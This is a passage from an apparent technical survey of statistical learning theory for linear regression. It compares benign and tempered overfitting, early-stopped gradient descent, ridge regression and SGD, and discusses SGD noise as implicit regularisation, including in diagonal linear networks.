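Doubling all the weights lowers the test error from 0.25 to 0.01. It also raises every training prediction from 1, the correct label, to 2, so the training error becomes as large as that of a model that always predicts zero. This happens because of the near-orthogonality that makes benign overfitting possible. A training input overlaps strongly with its own contribution to the weights, while a new input barely overlaps with that contribution. Scaling up the weights to correct the shrinkage for new inputs therefore makes the training predictions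 too large.

With fewer examples, the training error has to be even larger. Ranade and Sahai proved that when n is well above d/γ² but well below d/γ, where γ is the variance of the informative direction, some weighted sums of the training inputs predict well, but every sum that does so fits the training data worse than predicting zero does. They call this benign misfitting. In the example, the two thresholds are n = 5 and n = 500. The upper threshold is where S/n equals γ, so it follows from the built-in ridge penalty. The new result is that some weighted sums of the training inputs predict well with far fewer examples than the interpolator needs to do so.

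Their setup is deliberately simple, with no noise in the labels and with the nuisance parts of the training inputs exactly orthogonal and equally long. They report that the gap between the thresholds remains when the training inputs are Gaussian. Benign overfitting theory is still correct in this setting, but a model can meet the theory's condition on noise and still be far from the best available.

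### How narrow the conditions are

Bartlett and colleagues showed that few fixed spectra with infinitely many directions lead to benign overfitting. If the eigenvalues λᵢ are proportional to 1/(i^α log^β(i + 1)), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. The eigenvalues must fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they fall as any faster power of i, even i^−1.01, overfitting is not benign.

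The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues took eigenvalues that fall exponentially and added a small variance ε to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n, and the total added variance εp grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n. If εp is exponentially small, the number of original eigenvalues that exceed ε is proportional to n, which is too many directions to estimate.

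A suitable spectrum is not enough. Suppose we multiply each input by √2 or 0, with equal probability. The covariance stays the same, but about half of the inputs are now zero, and no weights can fit a non-zero label on a zero input. Bartlett and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the inputs have independent components along the eigenvectors. Tsigler and Bartlett need only a weaker condition, which in effect requires the tails of the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal and of similar length.

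Most of this theory concerns the Euclidean norm, because the minimum-norm solution then has an explicit formula. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to interpolators that minimise other norms, including the largest absolute weight, and to non-Gaussian inputs.

### Tempered overfitting

Overfitting that is not benign can still do limited harm. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues call overfitting tempered if the test error settles at a finite level above the best possible error as n grows, and catastrophic if the test error increases without limit.

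Overfitting is tempered when the eigenvalues are proportional to i^−α, with α > 1. The test error then tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance, so the excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ². This limit is a tenth of the noise variance when α = 1.1 and equals the noise variance when α = 2. The formula for the test error relies on approximations from statistical physics, but it closely matched simulations with Gaussian features.

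The harm persists because, for a power law, the effective rank r_k is about k/(α − 1). For r_k to exceed a multiple of n, the size of the head, k, must therefore grow in proportion to n, so k/n never goes to zero. Dividing the m-th cosine feature by m is enough to make the eigenvalues fall as 1/m². With infinitely many such features the overfitting would therefore be tempered, although Tsigler and Bartlett present their 2,000-feature fit as benign.

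In kernel regression, the eigenvalues often follow a power law. For the Laplace kernel with p-dimensional inputs, they fall as i^−(p+1)/p, so the lasting excess risk is about σ²/p. The eigenvalues of the smoother Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power, and the same analysis predicts catastrophic overfitting. Adding any fixed positive multiple of the identity to XXᵀ makes all these cases benign.

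In experiments from 2022, Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with some wrong labels. The test error of networks trained to fit every label levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Stopping training early brought the error close to zero.

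## How step size and stopping time limit what is learned

Early stopping helps because GD learns some directions much faster than others. It needs only a few steps in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, but may need millions where they hardly vary. For linear regression, an exact formula gives how fast GD learns each direction.

### What GD has learned after t steps

Let Σ̂ = XᵀX/n be the sample covariance and ŵ the minimum-norm interpolator. Since Xŵ = Y, the GD update becomes

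wₜ₊₁ − ŵ = (I − ηΣ̂)(wₜ − ŵ)

Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue λ, each GD step multiplies the distance to ŵ by 1 − ηλ. After t steps starting from zero, GD has therefore learned a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the component of ŵ in that direction. Ridge regression with penalty α learns a fraction λ/(λ + α). Functions that map each eigenvalue to such a fraction are called spectral filters.

The two filters are similar when α = 1/(ηt). The table compares them for a step size of η = 0.1, t = 1,000 steps and a penalty of α = 0.01.

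| Sample eigenvalue | Share learned by GD | Share learned by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.99996 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Ridge and GD both learn most of any component whose eigenvalue is well above 0.01 and very little of any whose eigenvalue is well below it. GD has the sharper cut-off. At an eigenvalue of 0.1, it misses 0.004% of the component, while ridge misses 9%. As long as ηλ is small, only the product ηt matters, so 10,000 steps of size 0.01 would give almost the same result.

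*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that no choice of α makes the two filters equal at every eigenvalue, but that stopped GD solves a ridge problem with a separate penalty, λ/((1 − ηλ)⁻ᵗ − 1), for each direction with eigenvalue λ. In the example, this penalty is about 0.01 for the smallest eigenvalue, 0.006 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 0.000004 for an eigenvalue of 0.1. Stopped GD is therefore a form of ridge regression that hardly penalises directions with large eigenvalues.

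### Bias and variance in each direction

Suppose the true weights have component c along an eigenvector, and a method learns a share g of the least-squares component. For test inputs with the same covariance as the training sample, that direction adds

(1 − g)²λc² + g²σ²/n

to the expected excess risk. The first term is bias, from the signal left unlearned. The second is variance. Label noise disturbs the least-squares weight more in weak directions, with variance σ²/(nλ), but the inputs also vary less there, so a fully learned direction always costs σ²/n. Learning it completely is better than ignoring it if its signal variance λc² exceeds σ²/n.

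The effective dimension D is the sum of g² over all directions, and the total variance is σ²D/n. Training for longer reduces the bias but raises D, and therefore the variance.

This formula also shows why GD is never much worse than ridge. With infinitely small steps, α = 1/t and x = λt, GD leaves a share e⁻ˣ unlearned. Ridge leaves 1/(1 + x), which is at least as large, so GD has no more bias in any direction. The share GD learns is at most 1.30 times the share ridge learns, so its variance is at most 1.30² = 1.69 times as large. Ali and colleagues derived this factor of 1.69, but for new inputs they could prove it only on average over true weights with no preferred direction. In that setting, ridge with the best penalty is optimal, and GD with the best stopping time has between 1 and 1.22 times its risk.

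GD can do much better than ridge when the signal lies in a direction with a large eigenvalue. Suppose the sample eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, there are a million examples, the noise variance is 1, and the true weight is 1 in the first direction and 0 in the rest. The best ridge penalty is about 0.002. It leaves 0.2% of the weight unlearned and has an effective dimension of about 17, for an excess risk of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. GD does best at ηt ≈ 8, where it leaves 0.03% of the weight unlearned and has an effective dimension of 2.5. Its excess risk is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of ridge's. Ridge could match GD's bias only with a smaller penalty, which would make it fit noise in many more directions.

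### One-pass SGD

For one-pass SGD, averaging the update over the next example gives

E[wₜ₊₁] − w* = (I − ηΣ)(wₜ − w*)

This recursion has the same form as the one for GD, but with the true covariance Σ and the true weights w* in place of Σ̂ and ŵ. After N steps of constant size η, SGD has on average learned a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᴺ of the true weight in direction i, where λᵢ is now an eigenvalue of Σ.

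The actual weights scatter around this average, and if the step size stays constant, label noise keeps them scattered however long training goes on. Researchers reduce the scatter by averaging the weights over many steps or shrinking the step size.

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, analysed averaging. The variance from label noise is at most a constant times

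(σ²/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᴺ]²

which is again a sum of squared shares. To simplify it, they split the spectrum at 1/(ηN). Above this cut-off the share is at most 1, and below it the share is at most ηNλᵢ. If k* is the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off, the effective dimension is

D = k* + (ηN)² Σᵢ>ₖ* λᵢ²

and the variance is about σ²D/N. A lower bound of the same form shows that only the constant factors could be improved.

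The same effective dimension appears when SGD shrinks its steps and returns the last weights. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*, studied a schedule that repeatedly halves the step size. When the halving starts early, N is n/log n instead of n, because the phase at full step size lasts n/log n steps and all the later phases together move the weights only about as far again. They also proved that, when the step sizes add up to the same total, shrinking the step size as a power of the step number gives no lower variance than halving it, up to constants.

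Suppose the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i⁻², the step size is 0.1 and N = 100,000, so ηN = 10,000. The first 100 eigenvalues are at or above the cut-off of 1/10,000, so k* = 100. The squares of the remaining eigenvalues sum to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying by (ηN)² gives 33, so D is about 133. Summing the squared shares directly gives about 103, so the simplified formula is close. The variance is about 0.0013σ², even though there are infinitely many directions.

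The next table shows the effect of making the step size ten times smaller. It assumes that the noise has variance 1, that the signal has variance 1 and lies in a single direction, and that a share e^(−ηNλ) of the signal is left unlearned.

| | ηN = 10,000 | ηN = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 133 | 42 |
| Variance | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |
| Bias, signal in direction 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias, signal in direction 50 | 0.0003 | 0.45 |
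| Bias, signal in direction 500 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The smaller step size is better for a signal in direction 1 and much worse for one in direction 50. SGD learns little of a signal in direction 500 with either step size. The full bound adds the signal's variance to σ², because signal that SGD has not yet learned disturbs its steps just as label noise does. Whether this randomness also regularises is a separate question.

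Step size and sample size limit how far one-pass SGD can lower its cut-off. The bounds require a step size of at most about 1/(4 tr Σ), where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues, and SGD takes only one step per example. With the halving schedule, the cut-off 1/(ηN) is therefore at least about 4 tr Σ · log n/n. GD has no such limit because it can reuse the same examples indefinitely.

But stopping after one pass can help when labels are noisy. With eigenvalues i⁻², an exact fit has a lasting excess risk equal to the noise variance. Zou and colleagues proved that the excess risk of one-pass SGD goes to zero on this spectrum, at a rate of N^(−1/2) if the true weights have finite length. It also goes to zero, at other rates, for every other power-law spectrum whose eigenvalues have a finite sum.

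### Early-stopped GD is never much worse than ridge

GD and ridge are harder to compare on new inputs, because the eigenvectors of Σ̂ differ from those of Σ. The eigenvalues can also be very different. With 100 examples and 10,000 tail directions of eigenvalue 0.01, the tail alone gives Σ̂ 100 non-zero eigenvalues near 1. These are 100 times larger than the true eigenvalues, and they set the speed at which GD learns.

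In the June 2026 version of *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu and colleagues nevertheless proved that early-stopped GD is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor. Their bound for GD contains an effective penalty

α̃ = 1/(ηt) + S/n

where S is the sum of the tail eigenvalues. Here 1/(ηt) comes from early stopping, and S/n is the ridge penalty built into the tail. Up to constants, the excess risk of GD is at most

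α̃² Σᵢ≤ₖ (w*ᵢ)²/λᵢ + Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ(w*ᵢ)² + σ²D/n, with D = k + Σᵢ>ₖ λᵢ²/α̃²

where the head is the k directions with eigenvalues above roughly α̃. Ridge regression has the same bound with α in place of 1/(ηt), and it also has a matching lower bound. GD stopped at t = 1/(ηα) therefore does at least as well as ridge, up to a constant.

The argument needs one extra step when D is comparable to n or larger. In that case, the excess risk of ridge is at least a constant multiple of σ², and GD can match it up to a constant factor by taking no steps and predicting zero. The excess risk of predicting zero equals the signal variance, which the theorem assumes is at most a fixed multiple of σ².

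The result no longer requires averaging over the true weights, though the constant factor may be larger than 1.69. It settles, up to constants, a question that Ali and colleagues left open.

The theorem doesn't cover negative ridge penalties, which can be the best choice when the built-in penalty is too strong. It also assumes steps small enough that ηλ is at most 1. With ηλ = 1.5, a single GD step would learn 1.5 times the least-squares component, overshooting it much as a negative penalty does. Wu and colleagues conjecture that GD with larger steps also matches ridge with negative penalties.

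### When one-pass SGD beats GD

Depending on the problem, either GD or one-pass SGD can outperform the other by more than any constant factor. GD can do better because it can run for any number of steps. It is more surprising that one-pass SGD can do better, since GD can reuse every example any number of times.

Wu and colleagues constructed a problem in which one direction has eigenvalue n^(−0.9) and a true weight of n^0.45, so the signal variance is 1. At least n² other directions share a total variance of about 1 and carry no signal. The built-in penalty S/n is then about 1/n. However long GD trains, it leaves a share of about

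(1/n) / n^(−0.9) = n^(−0.1)

of the true weight unlearned. Its excess risk is therefore at least of order n^(−0.2), while that of one-pass SGD is at most of order log n/n.

GD and one-pass SGD differ because of the tail. When GD returns to an example, the weights already contain a multiple of that example's tail, which helps reproduce its label. The error on the training examples can therefore reach zero before GD has learned the whole signal, at which point the updates stop. One-pass SGD sees only new examples, on which the tail weights hardly affect the prediction, so the error on each one still reflects the signal that SGD has yet to learn, and the updates continue to correct that error.

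Even without label noise, an exact fit can be much worse than a single pass of SGD when there are far more weights than examples.

The theorem describes what happens as n grows. With these exponents and a million examples, GD leaves about 20% of the weight unlearned, while SGD with the halving schedule leaves about 87%. By a rough calculation, SGD overtakes GD only near 10³⁰ examples.

SGD's advantage can appear much earlier if the signal direction is stronger. Suppose there are a million examples, the tail is as before, and the signal direction has eigenvalue 10⁻⁴. GD leaves about 1% of the weight unlearned, which gives a bias of 10⁻⁴. After half the examples, SGD with a constant step size of 1/4 leaves only e^(−12.5) of the weight unlearned, or about four millionths. Averaging its weights over the other half gives a variance of about 2σ²/n. If the noise variance σ² is 1, SGD's excess risk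 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, one-fiftieth of the GD bias alone.

### When GD is at least as good as SGD

GD is never worse than one-pass SGD by more than a constant factor if the spectrum decays quickly and without large gaps. The precise condition is that, for every cut-off μ below λ₁,

sum of the eigenvalues below μ ≤ constant × μ × number of eigenvalues above μ

This keeps the built-in penalty small. If k eigenvalues lie above μ, then S/n is at most a constant times μk/n, which is much less than μ when k is much less than n. The tail then barely interferes with learning in the head.

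For the eigenvalues i⁻² and μ = 1/10,000, the eigenvalues below the cut-off add up to about 0.01, and μ times the number of eigenvalues above the cut-off is also 0.01. Every power law i⁻ᵃ with a > 1 meets the condition, as do exponentially falling eigenvalues. The condition fails for the problem in which SGD beats GD, because the tail has a large total variance and only one eigenvalue is above it. It also fails for eigenvalues proportional to 1/(i logᵃ i) with a > 1. Both of these spectra allow benign overfitting, so a long tail that makes fitting the noise harmless can also prevent GD from learning the signal fully.

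Ridge regression does better than one-pass SGD on some problems and worse on others. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares them on problems that are easier for SGD, including those with Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues fall no faster than 1/i. On these problems, SGD needs at most logarithmically more examples than ridge to do as well, while on some of them ridge needs almost quadratically more examples than SGD. When the eigenvalues fall faster, SGD can run out of examples before it has learned the weaker directions.

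### Which methods achieve the best possible rate

Another way to compare the methods is by their worst result on a whole class of problems. Suppose the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i⁻ᵃ, with a > 1, and the true weights satisfy

Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−2r) (w*ᵢ)² ≤ constant

For r = 0 this limits only the total signal variance. Larger values of r require more of the signal to lie in the head. A method is minimax optimal if no other method's worst-case excess risk over the class falls faster with n. The best possible rate is n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). Wu and colleagues give the following results.

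| Method | r < (a − 1)/(2a) | (a − 1)/(2a) ≤ r ≤ 1 | r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Optimal | Optimal | Slower: n^(−2a/(1+2a)) |
| One-pass SGD | Slower: n^(−2r) | Optimal | Optimal |
| Early-stopped GD | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The entries for SGD ignore logarithmic factors. For a = 2, the excess risk of SGD falls more slowly than is possible when r is below 1/4. At r = 0.1, it falls as n^(−0.2), although n^(−0.29) is possible. Ridge has the same problem when r is above 1. At r = 2, its excess risk falls as n^(−0.8), although n^(−0.89) is possible, because ridge still shrinks the strong directions that GD has learned almost completely.

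The last row is about minimax optimality, which concerns the hardest problems in a class. SGD can still do much better than GD on some problems in the same class.

These comparisons assume that the linear model is correct. For GD and ridge, they also assume that the inputs have independent coordinates along the eigenvectors of Σ, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a constant scale. The SGD bounds need weaker conditions on the inputs. Each method also uses its best settings, which a user would have to estimate in practice, for example from held-out data.

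All of these results are for risk on the source distribution. The target covariance weights the same errors differently, and covariate shift also changes the effective dimension of SGD, so the methods may rank differently on the target.

### Using the same examples more than once

Combining GD and one-pass SGD may help because they have different strengths. Multi-pass SGD, which draws examples at random with replacement, is no better than GD in linear regression. Multi-epoch SGD instead goes through the whole dataset once before repeating any example. Its first epoch is one-pass SGD, and with very small steps and many epochs it approaches gradient flow, so with the right settings it can do at least as well as either method. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a single set of rules would let it always match or beat the better of the two, and whether data can be reused in a still better way.

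Repeating examples can make up for the limited number of steps in one pass. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) studies power-law problems in which the eigenvalues fall as i⁻ᵃ and the signal variance in direction i falls as i⁻ᵇ. Suppose a = 4 and b = 3, with n = 1,000,000 examples and a model large enough not to limit the result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one pass gives an excess risk of n^(−1/2), or 0.001. About n^(1/3) = 100 passes reduce it to n^(−2/3), or 0.0001, the best possible rate for such problems.

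Repeating the data a few times can be almost as useful as adding new data. In the same setting, for a fixed K, the error after K passes falls at the same rate as the error after one pass over K times as many examples. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) measures this benefit with an "effective reuse rate", the factor by which the dataset would have to grow for one-pass SGD to match K-pass SGD when both use their best learning rates. A rate close to K means that repeated examples are almost as useful as new ones.

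## Whether the randomness of SGD regularises

SGD picks its training examples at random, so two runs on the same data follow different paths. Paquette and colleagues showed that, in linear regression with squared loss, this randomness gives no benefit on either source or shifted test data when SGD samples repeatedly from a fixed dataset.

### Why noise cannot lower the average error

If SGD draws example i uniformly at random, the next weights are on average

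E[wₜ₊₁ | wₜ] = wₜ − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xwₜ − Y)

which is the GD update with the same step size. The right-hand side is linear in wₜ, apart from a constant, so the average over all earlier draws follows the same rule. If SGD and GD start at the same point, the average of SGD's weights after t steps is therefore exactly GD's weights after t steps.

Write w̄ₜ for the GD weights and C for the covariance matrix of SGD's weights around them. The expected excess risk of SGD on the target is then

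E[(wₜ − w*)ᵀ Σ_T (wₜ − w*)] = (w̄ₜ − w*)ᵀ Σ_T (w̄ₜ − w*) + tr(Σ_T C)

The cross term disappears because the deviations from w̄ₜ average to zero. The last term is the mean squared change these deviations cause in predictions on target inputs. This can't be negative for any target, so on average SGD does no better than GD. The same holds under model shift, with the target's best weights v* in place of w*.

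Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labels are 1, and the true weights are (1, 1). With a step size of 1, the first GD step from zero gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). The first SGD step gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The excess risk depends on the target distribution as follows.

| Target inputs | GD | SGD, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction | 0.5 | 1 |
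| Variance 1 along (1, 1) only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance 1 along (1, −1) only | 0 | 0.5 |

The noise costs nothing on the second target and accounts for the whole error on the third.

A single run can still beat GD by luck. Suppose the true weights were (1, 0) and the second label were wrong. The run that draws the first example would then reach the true weights, and GD would not. The other run would reach (0, 1), so the average excess risk on the first target would be 1, compared with 0.5 for GD. Luck matters less in large problems. Paquette and colleagues proved that, as the dimension grows, the test error of a single run concentrates around a value that one can calculate in advance.

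### How much the noise costs

To calculate that value, they replaced SGD with a continuous process that they call homogenised SGD. It follows gradient flow and adds random noise, whose covariance per SGD step is

η² M Σ̂, with M = (1/n)‖Xw − Y‖²

Here M is the mean squared training error and Σ̂ is the sample covariance. The noise vanishes at an exact fit, where M is zero, and it never moves the weights out of the span of the training inputs. The formula replaces each example's squared error with the average and drops a smaller term. This approximation is accurate when the problem has many dimensions and no single example dominates. Paquette and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the training and test errors of the two processes stay close over any fixed number of passes through the data, even if the steps are not small.

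Later steps shrink the noise that earlier steps added. Along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies it by about e^(−ηλ). Adding up what remains after t steps gives

C = η² ∫₀ᵗ Σ̂ e^(−2ηΣ̂(t−s)) M(s) ds

The noise also raises the training error, which in turn determines how much new noise SGD adds:

M(t) = M₀(t) + η² ∫₀ᵗ tr(Σ̂² e^(−2ηΣ̂(t−s))) M(s) ds

where M₀ is the training error of gradient flow at the same point in training. This is a Volterra equation, meaning that the present value depends on an integral over past values. Solving it for M gives C, and C gives the extra error on any target.

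When training continues until the model fits the data exactly, M goes to zero and so does the cost of the noise. SGD then ends at the same minimum-norm interpolator as GD. The cost also goes to zero if the step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough for training to finish. But if there are more examples than weights, labels are noisy and the step size stays constant, the cost settles at

(η/2) M∞ tr(Σ_T), with M∞ = M₀(∞) / (1 − (η/2) tr Σ̂)

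Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 100 weights, the inputs have a total variance of 1, and the label noise has variance 1. Least squares then has a training error of about 0.9 and an excess risk on the source of about 0.11. With η = 0.8, M∞ is 1.5 and the noise in SGD adds 0.6 to that excess risk. With η = 0.08, it adds about 0.04. On a target whose inputs have ten times the total variance, the noise adds ten times as much. How that variance is spread across directions makes no difference, because C is a multiple of the identity matrix here.

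With a ridge penalty α, training does not end at an exact fit even when there are more weights than examples, so some error remains. The factor tr(Σ_T) becomes tr(Σ_T Σ̂(Σ̂ + αI)⁻¹). Directions in which the training inputs vary much less than α contribute almost nothing, unless the target inputs vary a lot in those directions.

Paquette and colleagues compared their formulas with single runs of SGD on two problems. The first had 2,000 Gaussian inputs of equal variance. For the second, they took between 4,000 and 40,000 pictures of cars and planes from CIFAR-5M, a collection of several million small images, passed them through 6,000 random features and fitted a linear model. The predicted training and test errors closely matched the runs. In both problems the test data came from the source distribution, so the claim about shifted data rests on the proof, not on these experiments.

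### How speed can look like regularisation

SGD can still reach a lower test error than GD in the same number of passes, because it often trains much faster. GD is stable only if its step size is below 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance Σ̂. SGD has a lower limit, about 2/tr Σ̂, but it takes n steps per pass while GD takes one.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with noiseless labels, and the sample covariance has one eigenvalue of 1 and a hundred of 0.01. If each method uses half its largest stable step size, GD takes steps of 1 and SGD takes steps of 0.5. After 20 passes, GD has learned 18% of the weight in a weak direction (one with eigenvalue 0.01), and SGD has learned practically all of it. If the true weight in that direction is 1, GD has an excess risk of 0.0067 on the source and 0.67 on a target where the direction has variance 1. SGD has almost no excess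 risk on either. GD would reach the same solution after 1,000 passes, so an experimenter who stopped after 20 would wrongly conclude that SGD copes far better with shifted data.

Paquette and colleagues call this effect implicit conditioning. They compare SGD with momentum GD, a faster form of GD in which each step repeats part of the one before. Without a ridge penalty, their implicit-conditioning ratio is

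ICR = m / √(λ_max λ_min)

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and m is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by n. SGD needs about ICR times as many passes as momentum GD, so a ratio below 1 favours SGD. In the example above it is 0.02. The eigenvalues that Paquette and colleagues list give ratios of about 0.13 for MNIST, 0.44 for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for CIFAR-5M. For 2,000 examples with 1,930 independent Gaussian inputs, the ratio is about 27, so momentum GD is much faster there. SGD gains most when a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, as they are in most image data.

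This speed can also do harm. If the weak directions contain mostly label noise, SGD will have fitted more of that noise than GD after 20 passes. SGD overfits in the same cases as GD, but earlier in training. In the simulations with Gaussian inputs, SGD's test error fell and then rose as training went on.

### What the proof depends on

The first step of the proof needs squared loss, because the gradient is linear in the weights only for that loss. With logistic loss, for example, the average gradient over a set of random weights differs from the gradient at their average. Noise can then move the average path away from GD's, which could help or hurt. Paquette and colleagues leave such losses as an open problem.

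The second step needs a convex measure of test error. Squared error is convex on every target, and so is the largest squared error over several groups of people or several test sets, but the share of wrong classifications is not convex. Suppose GD outputs −0.1 for an input whose correct label is 1, and the noise in SGD changes this output by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. GD gets the sign wrong, while SGD gets it right 31% of the time. The same noise will sometimes make SGD misclassify an input that GD classifies correctly.

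The proof also assumes that SGD draws each example independently of the earlier draws, but most software runs multi-epoch SGD on shuffled data. With the two training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a shuffled pass always ends at the true weights (1, 1), while two GD steps of the same size reach only (0.75, 0.75). Shuffled SGD is therefore better after two steps, but this is again a difference in speed, since GD converges to (1, 1) if it continues.

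The theorem does not cover one-pass SGD, for a related reason. On average, one-pass SGD follows the path of GD on the source distribution, not on the training set, so the problems in which one pass beats GD do not contradict the theorem. One-pass SGD also uses every example once, while a multi-pass run that draws n times with replacement from n examples uses only about 63% of them, some more than once.

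### Linear models whose weights are products

The assumption that matters most for neural networks is that the model is linear in the trained parameters. A diagonal linear network makes predictions of the form xᵀβ, like any linear model, but trains two parameters for each weight:

βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²

Another common version uses βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) points out that the loss is convex in β but not in u and v. The gradient is no longer linear in the parameters, so the average path of SGD can differ from the path of GD.

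Suppose every uⱼ and vⱼ starts at the same value a, so that all weights start at zero. Gradient flow then reaches an exact fit that depends on a. For large a, this fit is close to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, and for small a, it is close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which is usually sparse. For the single data point x = (2, 1), y = 5, gradient flow ends at (2.04, 0.92) for a = 1, at (2.42, 0.15) for a = 0.1, and at (2.49, 0.02) for a = 0.01.

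Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, found that noise in SGD has the same effect as a smaller a. The reason is visible in a single step. If the prediction for the sampled example is too high by r, SGD multiplies uⱼ by 1 − ηrxⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + ηrxⱼ. (The step size η here absorbs constant factors.) The product uⱼvⱼ therefore changes by a factor of

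(1 − ηrxⱼ)(1 + ηrxⱼ) = 1 − η²r²xⱼ²

Gradient flow keeps uⱼvⱼ at its starting value of a², so √(uⱼvⱼ) acts as the effective starting scale, and each step of SGD makes it smaller. Over a whole run, the scale shrinks by a factor of about

exp(−½ η² qⱼ Σₜ Mₜ)

where qⱼ is the mean square of the j-th input and Mₜ is the mean squared training error at step t. If qⱼ is 1 and the training error stays at 1 for 10,000 steps, the factor is 0.61 for η = 0.01 and 0.01 for η = 0.03. The longer the training error stays high, the sparser the final solution.

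GD with finite steps also shrinks the scale, but less than SGD does. GD averages rxⱼ over the examples before squaring, whereas SGD in effect averages the squares. The difference is the variance of rxⱼ across examples, which is why the extra shrinkage depends on random sampling.

Pesme and colleagues proved that a continuous version of SGD with a sufficiently small step size converges, with high probability, to the exact fit that gradient flow would reach from the smaller scale. They also ran ordinary SGD on 40 examples with 100 Gaussian inputs, of which only five affected the labels. SGD had a lower test error than GD over a range of starting scales. GD restarted from the smaller scale given by the formula reached about the same solution as SGD. For very large a, they expect the advantage to disappear, because the parameters then hardly move relative to their size and the network behaves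 like ordinary linear regression. This agrees with the theorem of Paquette and colleagues.

Whether noise favours sparse solutions depends on the kind of noise. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a similar model with sparse true weights. They proved that SGD recovers these weights from any starting point if random noise is added to the labels during training. GD overfits and ends at dense solutions with large norms, as does SGD with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. The gradient noise created by noisy labels depends on the current parameters and pushes them towards values where that noise is smaller.

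Large steps can strengthen the effect. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* describes how the training loss first falls and then levels off above zero, after which noise drives the changes in the parameters. By the formula above, the effective scale keeps shrinking during a long plateau at a high training error, which is one reason to expect sparse solutions.

The size of the effect varies widely between settings. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended the analysis to networks with any number of layers. They proved that finite steps change the outcome in the same way as a different starting point would, and that the change is at most proportional to the largest step size. They also argue that this change does not directly promote sparsity, because it mainly affects the weights that move during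 training and penalises non-zero values for exactly those weights. In their experiments, with 20 examples and 100 weights that started at 10⁻⁵, the step size mattered far less than the starting scale. Gradient flow already finds a nearly sparse solution from such a small start, so noise could improve it only slightly. Pesme and colleagues used larger starting scales, such as 0.01 and 0.1.

### Gradient variance as a hidden penalty

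*A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) offers a more general explanation of why noise might help. A model that would change a lot if trained on a different training set tends to do worse on new data than on its training data. Statisticians often estimate this sensitivity with the bootstrap, which resamples the data they already have. SGD also resamples its data, and the gradients of different examples differ more where the solution is more sensitive.

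Lan and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the gap between training and test error, assuming that steps are small and that replacing one training example changes the solution only slightly. One of the bound's two terms is the gradient variance that accumulates during training. They then use an earlier result by Smith and colleagues that SGD with shuffled examples behaves as if the loss contained a small penalty on the gradient variance. SGD would therefore keep this part of the bound small without an explicit penalty.

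In linear regression, this penalty does not favour any exact fit over another, because every example's gradient, and therefore the variance, is zero at all of them. Lan and colleagues extend the penalty to sampling with replacement by analogy. For linear regression with squared loss, the extension does not describe SGD's average path, which is exactly the path of GD and contains no such term. In a diagonal network, the variance is also zero at every exact fit, but the noise during training changes which fit SGD reaches.

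The experiments support the account mainly for problems with several separate minima. Lan and colleagues built two-dimensional training losses by averaging 30 randomly drawn functions that share a minimum at one good point. The random draw often creates a second minimum with low training loss but high loss on the full population. The average test loss was 5.3 for SGD and at least 11 for GD, both with and without Gaussian noise. They also added penalties of this kind explicitly to SGD when training a diagonal network and an image classifier on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Test loss fell when the penalties were not too strong. This shows that such penalties can be useful, but not that SGD already applies them.

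### Shifted test data

None of the experiments by Paquette et al., Pesme et al., Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, or Lan et al. used shifted test data. The bootstrap argument also gives little reason to expect a benefit on such data, because resampling the training set imitates drawing a new sample from the source distribution and gives no information about how the target differs.

For diagonal networks, Pesme and colleagues used inputs with variance 1 in every direction, so their test error is the squared distance between the learned and the true weights. Under covariate shift, the excess risk on any target is at most this squared distance times the largest eigenvalue of Σ_T. If noise helps SGD recover sparse true weights almost exactly, the model will therefore also be accurate on shifted inputs, unless their variance is very large.

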